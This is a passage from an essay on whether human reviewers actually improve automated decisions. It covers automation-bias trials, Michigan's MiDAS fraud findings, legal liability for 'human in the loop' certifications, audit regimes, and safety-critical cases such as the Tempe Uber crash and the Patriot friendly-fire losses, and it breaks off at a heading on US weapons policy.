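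Trials with language models have had similar results, although the best known is now dated because it used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest benefit from GPT-4 in patient care tasks.

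The more recent *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those who received advice containing errors scored 73.3%. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice, but their training did not fully protect them from its errors.

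Stronger models may leave reviewers with less to contribute. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which better models produced better work before human review but not after it. Reviewers often edited the best output back towards the average. Fuqua's account is a blogger's summary, so it deserves less weight than the trials above, but it fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was better than the person.

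### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

A real case in Michigan resembles that of the invented benefits agency. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The state later reviewed the fraud findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The system decided 40,195 cases by itself, and 85% of its fraud findings were wrong. In another 22,589 cases, where people had some involvement, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong.

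Nobody assigned the cases at random, and the people who handled them may have received stronger ones, so the comparison doesn't show that human involvement halved the error rate. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations that MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as fraud. If staff mostly saw claims with a reply or other evidence, their cases could have had a lower error rate before anyone reviewed them.

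Suppose that both groups started with 85 wrong flags and 15 right ones in every 100, and that staff kept all 15 right ones. To end with 44% of findings wrong, staff would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong flags, or 86%, leaving 12. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. An error rate of 85% might make any caseworker suspicious, but it seems more likely that differences between the cases explain part of the gap.

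"Some involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to clicking a button, and the staff still left nearly 10,000 people with a wrong finding of fraud. The case is good evidence that a human in the loop cannot make a very bad system safe, but we can't infer much from it about how much the humans helped.

### When reviewers help

Reviewers have the best chance of improving a decision when they have information the system lacks. A caseworker who has Alex Morgan's date of birth can correct a mistaken identity even if the system generally predicts fraud better. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County may have had this advantage because they could consider the report of neglect as well as the tool's score.

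People can also lose their independence if they see the output too soon. The Nottingham readers found far more of the missed cancers before they had the AI's prompts. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to decide provisionally before seeing its suggestion. The agency could have caseworkers read the file and record a view before the score appears, and send disagreements to a colleague. This takes longer than confirming a score, but it produces a record of what caseworkers think without the system.

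In many places, two readers independently assess each breast screening exam, with arbitration when they disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two. The programme found about as many cancers with half as many human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In the paper's own study, AI read first and a person read second. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from AI rather than from a person. Even so, final accuracy was lower with AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

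Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took more effort, because they had to type in the right value as well as flag the mistake. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who favoured automation. In the Nottingham study, reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more, so a system that raises many alarms leaves people less time to notice what it missed.

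Allegheny County required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists such rules among the measures that researchers should test. These rules might prevent careless overrides, but Beck and colleagues' findings suggest that they would also discourage good ones. An agency that wants caseworkers to reject wrong flags could at least make rejecting a flag as quick as confirming it.

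Feedback should help people learn which outputs to doubt, but the evidence for it is thinner. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the rest. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, however, the accuracy of the early suggestions had little effect. People may need to hear about the specific errors they missed. Changing how doctors receive advice may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, doctors scored significantly higher with a nudge meant to help them match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

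Reviewers have an easier job when a system's errors follow a known pattern. Gaube and colleagues note that whether people catch errors depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect. A caseworker who knows that the fraud system confuses people with the same name can check every flag for that mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and AI separate parts of a task. Only three of their experiments had tried this, and the average gain was small and could have been due to chance.

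### Review as a hearing

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes, and Green himself makes much of their case. He writes that officials should respond to a person's circumstances, and that an algorithm cannot adapt its rules to a situation its designers did not foresee. Automated decisions also threaten due process when people receive no notice or have no real chance to challenge them. Research he cites found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

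This reply is strongest for appeals. A reviewer is most likely to improve a decision when they have information the system never had, and a claimant can provide it by explaining, for example, that a form was late because of a hospital stay. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or money to appeal. An agency can reduce that problem by contacting the claimant before it stops payment.

The argument is much weaker for routine confirmation, because a caseworker who never opens the file hasn't considered the person's case. Accountability also has to extend to the managers who set the workload and chose the system. Otherwise the caseworker becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

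### Testing the reviewer as well as the system

Green wants an agency to show that the system and its human oversight both work before using them in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to justify the use in writing. A use that violates basic rights would be unacceptable even with a human reviewer. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the system is and how much discretion the decision needs. A reliable system could largely handle decisions that follow fixed rules, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Where the system is unreliable and the decision needs discretion, people should decide without it.

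Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have people work with the system would test the two together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the published report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff use the system.

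This would cost time and money, and the agency would meanwhile keep using its existing process, which may also be inaccurate or biased. Staff may also pay more attention in a test than on a busy working day. But the experiments above justify putting the burden of proof on the agency, since training, explanations and the power to override have all failed to guarantee good review. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher from a recent study of grading, who said that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

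The fraud agency could run much of the test without leaving any claimant unprotected. It already knows that, without caseworkers, every flag would have stopped a payment. Investigators who did not know the caseworkers' decisions could examine a random sample of flags, including dismissed ones, and count how many errors the caseworkers corrected and how many they introduced.

To compare two ways of reviewing, such as showing the score before or after the caseworker's own judgement, the agency could assign flags to them at random. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

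n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

flags, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome of interest. Suppose again that 5% of flags are wrong and caseworkers correct 90% of the errors they detect. If the new method raises detection from 40% to 50%, the share of flags that remain wrong falls from 3.2% to 2.75%, and each group would need over 22,000 flags. With 10,000 flags a year, the test would take more than four years. But if the agency plants test claims that it knows to be honest, it can measure detection directly, and about 385 planted claims per group would do. It would need somewhat more if a few caseworkers handle most of them.

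Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a similar design to isolate the effect of the AI label. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had awarded it and others that AI had. An agency could do the same with its planted claims. It should also repeat the test, because people's use of a system can change as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing trials that account for this.

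Sceptics would have good reason to accept a particular form of review if such tests showed, over many months and at a normal workload, that reviewers removed more harm than they added. Green would still object to using a system where its use is unjust even if its decisions are accurate. People who defend review because it improves accuracy should give up any form of it that adds as much harm as it removes, or that does no better than an improved system alone. Those who defend it because it protects dignity would need different evidence, such as whether claimants had the chance to explain themselves to someone who had read the file and could restore the payment.

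## What a contractor's certification of human involvement can prove

An agency that hasn't tested its reviewers may instead ask the contractor to certify that the fraud system was "developed with a human in the loop". The signed certification records what the contractor said and when, so the agency can hold the contractor to it later, but it doesn't make the system safer or the caseworkers more careful. Its usefulness depends on what the signer knew and on whether the wording is specific enough to be false.

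### Who signs, and what they can know

The person who signs the certification is usually an officer with authority to bind the company, who probably didn't label any claims or write any of the code. If the contractor trained the scoring model, the officer can ask for the labelling instructions, the data workers' pay records and the test report. If the contractor licensed the language model that writes the explanations, the officer may have only the developer's account of how people took part in training it, and the developer may decline to provide one.

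An integrator in this position can certify its own work, attach the developer's written statement and say plainly that it has not verified that statement. Vouching for the statement is risky. According to Mondaq, a defence contractor can incur liability for fraud by misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data, for example by licensing a commercial model and selling it as "purpose-built". Contractors also remain responsible for performance under the contract, and AI providers do not take over that responsibility, according to National Law Review's *Can Government Contractors Use AI?* (2026).

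A certification also goes out of date quickly. One signed in May for version 4.2 is no evidence about version 4.3, whose labels an AI system may have written. Mondaq notes that contracting officers now ask whether retraining after the award is ordinary maintenance or a change outside the contract. A certification that names a version and an expiry date avoids some disputes over this question.

A certification also has to describe the system that the agency will use. In 2025 Georgia Tech's research contracting body paid $875,000 to settle allegations that included an inflated cybersecurity score. The government said the score described a "fictitious" environment instead of the computers that handled its data, according to Mondaq's *From Yellow Jackets To Red Flags*. A supplier could similarly describe the careful human labelling of a demonstration system and then deliver a different system.

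### When a false statement becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act is the main US law against defrauding the federal government. Congress passed it in 1863 after contractors had cheated the Union army. The US Code's *False claims* (2010) makes a person liable for knowingly presenting a false or fraudulent claim for payment, knowingly making a false statement that is material to such a claim, or causing someone else to do either. A model developer that knowingly gave an integrator a false account of its data workers to support a federal bid could therefore be sued even if it had no contract with the agency.

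The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private people can also sue on its behalf (a *qui tam* suit) and keep a share of the money. Whoever sues has to show that the claim was false, that the defendant knew it was false, and that the falsehood was material, meaning roughly that it could affect whether the government paid.

Falsity is easiest to show when the certification is express, such as a signed form stating that investigators labelled every training claim when an AI system labelled half of them. Under the theory of implied certification, a contractor can also be liable for what an invoice leaves out. *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts mental health clinic, set the conditions for this theory.

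Yarushka Rivera, a 17-year-old covered by the public health programme Medicaid, died of a seizure after treatment at a clinic. According to her parents' complaint, only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed, and the supposed psychiatrist who prescribed her medicine was a nurse with no authority to prescribe unsupervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy. The codes contained no false statement about licences, but anyone reading them would have assumed that qualified people had provided the therapy.

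The Court held that a claim like this can be fraudulent, at least if it makes specific representations about the goods or services and the contractor's silence about breaking a material requirement makes those representations misleading half-truths. It compared such half-truths to a résumé that lists a "retirement" that was really a prison term for bank fraud. It sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the parents had made out their claim.

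The Court also called the test of materiality "demanding". It rejected the government's argument that any breach is material if it entitles officials to refuse payment. The government had conceded at the hearing that this could include a health contractor's use of foreign staplers. Officials cannot make a requirement material simply by calling it a condition of payment, although the label is relevant. A requirement can be material even if the contract never states it, such as a requirement that guns being supplied can shoot. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the breach, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

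This affects how much an agency can achieve by declaring its AI terms important. The law firm Baker Botts reported, in analyzing the March draft of the General Services Administration's clause, that the White House budget office had declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". After *Escobar*, a court would consider that declaration alongside what agencies did when they found a breach.

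Knowledge includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), pharmacies had reported their higher retail prices as "usual and customary" while offering many customers discounts. A lower court excused them because someone could reasonably have read the phrase as the pharmacies did. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because knowledge depends on what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim. A company is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and avoids checking.

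### Could "developed with a human in the loop" be false?

Suppose a federally funded benefits agency buys the fraud-detection system, and the signed bid certifies human involvement. Data workers labelled a tenth of the training claims and an AI system labelled the rest. An engineer who thinks the certification is fraudulent must first find an interpretation that makes it untrue. Mitchell and colleagues use a broad definition that covers both labelling and making decisions, and under that definition a tenth of the labels is enough to make the certification true. It might be true even without those labels if a manager decided to release the system.

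*Escobar* concerned a clinic that failed to disclose that it had broken specific rules on qualifications and supervision. If no rule or contract term requires people to label the claims, the contractor hasn't broken one by using AI. The engineer could still argue that the sentence is a half-truth because it leaves out the AI's labels, but implied certification would then give that argument little support.

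Context can make the words more definite. If an official asked in writing, "Does a person check each flag before a payment stops?", and the contractor answered, "Yes, the product has a human in the loop", a court could read the answer as a statement about caseworkers. A contractor would also be easier to challenge if it certified "human oversight" based on its labels, because that phrase usually refers to runtime, as Ditz and colleagues noted.

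Suppose the contractor's sales director had written in an email, "They think caseworkers confirm every flag. Don't correct them." Under *SuperValu*, the contractor could not then defend itself by arguing that other people might honestly use the phrase for labelling. But the email would prove only what the contractor knew, and the engineer would still have to establish that the statement was false. In *SuperValu*, the trial court had already found that the reported prices were false.

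Materiality would also depend partly on the agency's conduct. The engineer's case would be stronger if the agency had rejected a cheaper bid because that bid relied on AI labels. It would be much weaker if officials had learned about the AI labels in March and paid every invoice in full until December.

The possible recovery is large enough to make a contractor cautious. Suppose the agency paid $1.2 million in 12 monthly invoices, and would have paid $300,000 less for a system with AI labels. Three times that loss is $900,000. Penalties would add $120,000 at the $10,000 per claim cited by the Court in *Escobar*, a rate that rises with inflation. National Law Review advises contractors to avoid misleading statements about the extent of human involvement and to keep records of their requirements for human review. A contractor that follows this advice by choosing vaguer words would reduce its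 legal risk but tell the agency less.

### What enforcement has reached so far

The nearest precedents come from cybersecurity, where contractors have certified their own compliance for years. The closest may be the case of Illumina, which sold genetic sequencing machines to federal agencies. Mintz's *"False" Sense Of Security* (2025) reports that the company paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had falsely represented its software as meeting international and US security standards. Illumina denied the allegations. Like a case about a false claim of human labelling, this one concerned how a company had built its product, but the government could compare Illumina's software with published standards, and no such standard exists for "human in the loop".

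A self-assessment can be very wrong. LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, gave itself the highest possible score, 110, for implementing a set of security controls. Government assessors later gave it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company paid $507,144 in a settlement, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, although the Department of Justice (DOJ) alleged no data breach. The case shows that officials can catch a false self-certification by repeating the assessment, but only if both sides use the same criteria.

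More often, an insider reveals the problem. In November 2026 the DOJ announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, after ILC's former director of security sued. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts it as the 17th settlement under the department's cyber-fraud initiative, and whistleblowers started 11 of those cases. ILC's outside consultants had told the company that dozens of controls were missing. For a claim about human labelling, the most likely witnesses would be the data workers and their managers, who may work for another company in another country and never see the certification.

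Whistleblowers' suits face constitutional challenges. On 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a Florida judge's ruling that the suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officers, but sent two other constitutional arguments back to the district court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts. If any of these challenges succeeds, agencies will depend more on their own audits.

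The DOJ has also pursued contractors over certifications unrelated to cybersecurity. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First False Claims Act Case Targeting DEI Programs* reports that in April 2026 IBM agreed to pay $17 million over allegations that it had certified compliance with anti-discrimination rules while running diversity programmes the department considered unlawful. IBM denied the conduct. Mondaq says the department now also pursues AI misrepresentations. But these settlements ended the disputes without a ruling on what a phrase like "human in the loop" means.

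The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also act against false claims about AI, the SEC to protect investors and the FTC to protect customers. In most of their best-known cases about human involvement, the companies hid human work instead of falsely claiming it. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had told investors that its drive-through ordering system eliminated human order-takers, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with claiming that purchases were automated when workers completed them by hand.

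The FTC also finalised an order in 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC need not prove that a company intended to deceive, and it considers what reasonable customers would understand, so vague wording protects a company less against the FTC than in a fraud suit. The FTC's willingness to act on AI has varied, though. In December 2025 it set aside an order from the previous year against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened AI innovation.

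### The humanwashing argument and a reply

*Humanwashing* gives a reason to distrust a contractor's certification of human involvement even when nobody could prove it false. Wilson and colleagues liken such claims to a company's "greenwashing" of its environmental record. They cite a typical definition of human in the loop, an approach that keeps human input in the decision process "at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. Readers still take "human in the loop" as a promise of safety.

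Wilson and colleagues also see a legal motive for vagueness. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have benefited from mentioning a human without saying what that person did. Wilson and colleagues want to know who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. They would treat a claim about human involvement in decisions as probable humanwashing if the human has no evident effect.

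A supplier could reply that people should define "human in the loop" instead of giving it up. Engineers, buyers and lawmakers already use the phrase, and banning it would not prevent equally empty claims about "human-centred" products. Gaube and colleagues show how specific a description can be. In their example of an AI system that evaluates job applicants, the person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and make their own. Someone who studies results across applicants can stop the evaluation module and warn the others, and compliance staff can stop it and propose corrections. They also specify how staff decide when to intervene and whom they report to.

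This reply answers the complaint about vagueness, but once a supplier has written such a description, the phrase "human in the loop" adds nothing to it. The description also doesn't show whether the people have any effect, because a company can write a detailed procedure that its staff ignore. A buyer can safely accept the phrase as a heading if it is followed by a definite statement that someone can check.

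### What the existing checks test

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment before it places a high-risk system on the market. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including decisions on public benefits, the provider does this through internal control. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to examine the fraud system. A provider that assesses itself honestly still has to consider whether its screens let people oversee the system effectively, a question that a supplier could avoid if it relied only on its labelling records.

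A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. Providers of certain biometric systems need one if they have not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, and many AI components of regulated products, such as medical devices, also go through outside assessment under the law for that product. The body examines the documentation and the quality system, and can test the AI system itself. Its certificate for a listed high-risk use lasts up to four years, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Even this stricter procedure takes place before a particular agency's caseworkers start using the system, so it can't measure how they perform under a heavy workload.

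ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An accredited auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects failures. Certificates normally run for three years, with yearly follow-up audits. A certified contractor has probably thought about who is responsible for the fraud system. But it may still sell a version that stops payments with no person involved, because the standard lets the organisation decide that based on its own risk assessment.

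The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) combines a contractor's own statement with an outside check. Each year, a senior company official affirms that the company meets the security requirements for its level. For many companies that handle sensitive information, an accredited outside assessor was to examine documents, interview staff and test controls every three years. These methods would suit human oversight well. An assessor could read the agency's review procedure, ask caseworkers what they do when a file is missing, and watch one of them reject a flag.

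The Pentagon suspended third-party assessment in July 2026, before it was due to become a general requirement that November. Alspach's *CMMC* (2026) reports that companies must still assess themselves and meet the underlying security rules. In September, a Pentagon memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment. Cost was a large part of the reason. The head of a five-person company told Congress in November that preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any faults would cost it just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. He wanted the Pentagon to keep the standard but apply it to less information.

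Many companies have continued anyway. In a survey of defence suppliers, 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had an outside assessor's certificate, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The survey comes from Redspin, which employs certified assessors and so has an interest in the result. CMMC may eventually cover AI, because a defence law for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and build it into the programme. The framework addresses threats such as poisoned training data and tampering, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), so a supplier could satisfy it without employing any human reviewers.

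California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. State law can help make auditors independent and accountable, but unless the law or the contract requires the audit to cover reviewers' performance, the auditor can properly examine only the supplier's documents and procedures.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it mainly tests | Does it measure reviewers at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's self-certification | The supplier | Nothing, unless the supplier tests before signing | No |
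| EU internal control | The provider | Paperwork and the provider's own processes | No, though the design must allow effective oversight |
| EU notified body | An independent body | Paperwork, processes and sometimes the product | No, because it comes before use by a particular agency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited auditor | The organisation | No |
| CMMC self-assessment | The contractor, with a yearly affirmation | The contractor's security controls | No |
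| CMMC outside assessment (suspended) | An accredited assessor | Whether security controls work in practice | No, but its methods could |

### A statement that an auditor can check

For the fraud system, the contractor could replace "developed with a human in the loop" with this invented statement:

> This statement covers version 4.2 of the fraud system, delivered on 1 March 2027. Twelve fraud investigators employed by the contractor labelled all 40,000 claims used to train the scoring model. The contractor did not train the language model that writes the explanations, and does not vouch for how its developer trained it. The system cannot stop a payment until a caseworker has opened the claimant's file and confirmed the flag. The caseworker can reject any flag on the same screen. For each decision, the system records its version, the score, the documents shown, the caseworker's name, the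 times of opening and deciding, and the outcome. It keeps these records for six years. This statement lapses on 28 February 2028, or earlier if the contractor changes either model or the threshold for a flag.

Each sentence of the certification describes something the contractor did or built. The contractor can't honestly certify that caseworkers have enough time or are allowed to disagree with the system, because the agency controls both. The agency would add its own statement, for example, that each caseworker has passed a two-day course, may reject a flag without a manager's consent and receives at most 40 flags a day.

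The statement covers every flag because a wrong flag could leave someone without money for rent. A supplier could promise less when the stakes are lower. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. A certification based on this approach would have to specify the value and define who counts as vulnerable.

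An auditor could ask for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling records | Compares the investigators' hours with the number of labels | Labels that an AI system wrote |
| Change history | Compares the version in use with the version certified | A lapsed statement |
| Decision logs | Matches stopped payments with caseworkers' confirmations | Payments that stopped without a caseworker |
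| Override rates | Compares caseworkers, districts and times of day | A caseworker who confirms everything |
| Tests with planted errors | Adds flags that the auditor knows to be wrong | The share of wrong flags that caseworkers catch |
| Staffing and training records | Divides working hours by the number of flags | Too little time to read a file |

Simple arithmetic can expose some false statements. If the investigators' pay records show 400 hours for 40,000 labels, they spent an average of 36 seconds on each claim. That would be enough time to glance at a claim an AI system had already labelled, but hardly enough to read a bank statement. If caseworkers spent 600 hours on 10,000 flags, they had an average of 3.6 minutes for each.

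The logs need to record more than the click. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion site, gives the hypothetical example of an organisation trying to explain why a clinician overrode an AI recommendation six months earlier. The organisation would need to know what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation and whether the clinician could have intervened at that moment. The post says that many organisations can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can reconstruct the rest. An auditor of the fraud system should also compare its logs with the agency's separate payment records, since a faulty system may not log its own failures.

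An override rate is weak evidence by itself. In the earlier invented example, caseworkers reviewed 10,000 flags, correctly rejecting 180 and wrongly rejecting 95, for an override rate of 2.75%. Rejecting 275 flags at random would give the same rate but catch only about 14 of the 500 wrong flags.

An auditor can tell these two apart by planting errors. If caseworkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they catch 16 of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%, so the auditor could not confirm that they meet a required rate of 70%. The planted errors should include late filers as well as mistaken identities, or caseworkers could pass by catching only the easy ones.

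The agency also has to decide what rate is good enough, and existing research is little help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. The agency will have to base the pass mark on the harm a missed error would do to a claimant, and write it into the contract before the test.

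Suppose the payment records then show 300 payments stopped without a caseworker's confirmation. The contractor's statement that the system "cannot stop any payment" without one was false, however "loop" is defined. A fraud case would still depend on what the contractor knew when it sent its invoices. It would also depend on how the agency responds. If officials read the auditor's report and keep paying in full, they will give the contractor its best argument that the missing confirmations did not matter.

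## What safety-critical settings demand of human control

An agency that inserts errors among its fraud flags to test its caseworkers has to decide for itself what share they must catch. Engineers who design chemical plants, where a failure can kill, usually start by assuming that a person responding to an alarm will fail about one time in ten, and they add other safeguards if that is not good enough. Accident investigators have studied what happens when designers rely on a person more heavily than that, and US lawmakers are debating how much human judgement a weapon needs.

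### A person as one layer of protection

The engineers' method is called layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a fault would start an accident, list the safeguards that could stop it, and give each safeguard a probability of failing when needed. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly accident rate is

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where f is the yearly rate of the starting fault and each p is one safeguard's probability of failure.

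Suppose a faulty pump control would make a fuel tank overflow once in 100 years on average. One safeguard is an operator who hears a high-level alarm and closes a valve. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, uses a working figure of one failure in ten for a simple response like this. With the operator, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years. If the plant's target is once in 100,000 years, it needs a further hundredfold reduction from another safeguard, such as an automatic valve that fails once in every 100 times it is needed. IEC 61511, the international standard for such automatic systems, groups them into bands by reliability. The lowest band starts at one failure in ten, which is usually the best rate assumed for an operator.

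The operator earns this credit only if an alarm signals the problem and works independently of the equipment that caused it. The operator also needs training in what to do and enough time to do it, and the valve has to work. If the alarm sounds ten seconds before the tank overflows and the valve takes two minutes to close, p is 1 and the accident rate is still 1 in 100.

A second operator at the same screen adds less protection than one might expect, because both operators depend on the same alarm. If each operator independently fails one time in ten, both fail one time in 100. But if the alarm fails 5% of the time, the probability that neither acts is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Something similar happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, when a gauge stuck while a tank was filling. The operators' alarms relied on that gauge and never sounded. A separate switch that should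 have stopped the flow also failed. Petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded.

People who review AI outputs usually get no alarm when an output is wrong, because a wrong flag looks just like a right one. The caseworkers in the earlier invented example left 64% of wrong flags uncorrected, and even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment let more than half of the wrong suggestions stand. A safety engineer could not credit either group with the usual one-in-ten failure rate. That rate is a convention for rare emergencies with simple responses, and an agency should not simply adopt it for fraud flags. The agency could still use the same method, which is to estimate how often the person fails and then add safeguards to reach the target.

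### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances below assume a steady 43 miles an hour, about the car's speed before it began to slow.

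| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 108 metres | The sensors detected Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds | 23 metres | The system recognised an emergency but held back its response |
| About 1 second | 19 metres | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | A warning sounded and the car began to slow |

In the first few seconds, the system classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist.

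The warning gave the operator a fifth of a second, which is too little time for anyone to take over a car. Even without the warning, she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when automation usually works. Uber had removed two safeguards: the second crew member and Volvo's own emergency braking, which it disabled whenever its system was driving. It was relying on one person to do a monotonous job, and it rarely reviewed the video it recorded of operators. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment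 in 2023. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber.

### The Patriot losses

An attentive person with the power to decide can also fail. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot's radar and software track aircraft and missiles and classify some as threats. The battery's crew was supposed to judge whether a target was hostile and decide whether to fire. They had about a minute to do this, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry.

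The battery crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and it seemed to be coming towards them. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that automatically answers an electronic query, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the software, but the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the target as its path changed.

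Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A 2005 review of the system's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic. It recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also noted that the system had many opportunities for error, with about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units in the area. If each unit had tracked even a tenth of those flights, there would have been 246,000 encounters, and an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce two or three mistaken engagements.

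The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The operators at Buncefield depended on the stuck gauge in the same way. A minute might have been enough for the Patriot crew if someone with an independent view of the airspace could have told them that a British jet was returning.

### Human judgement in US weapons policy

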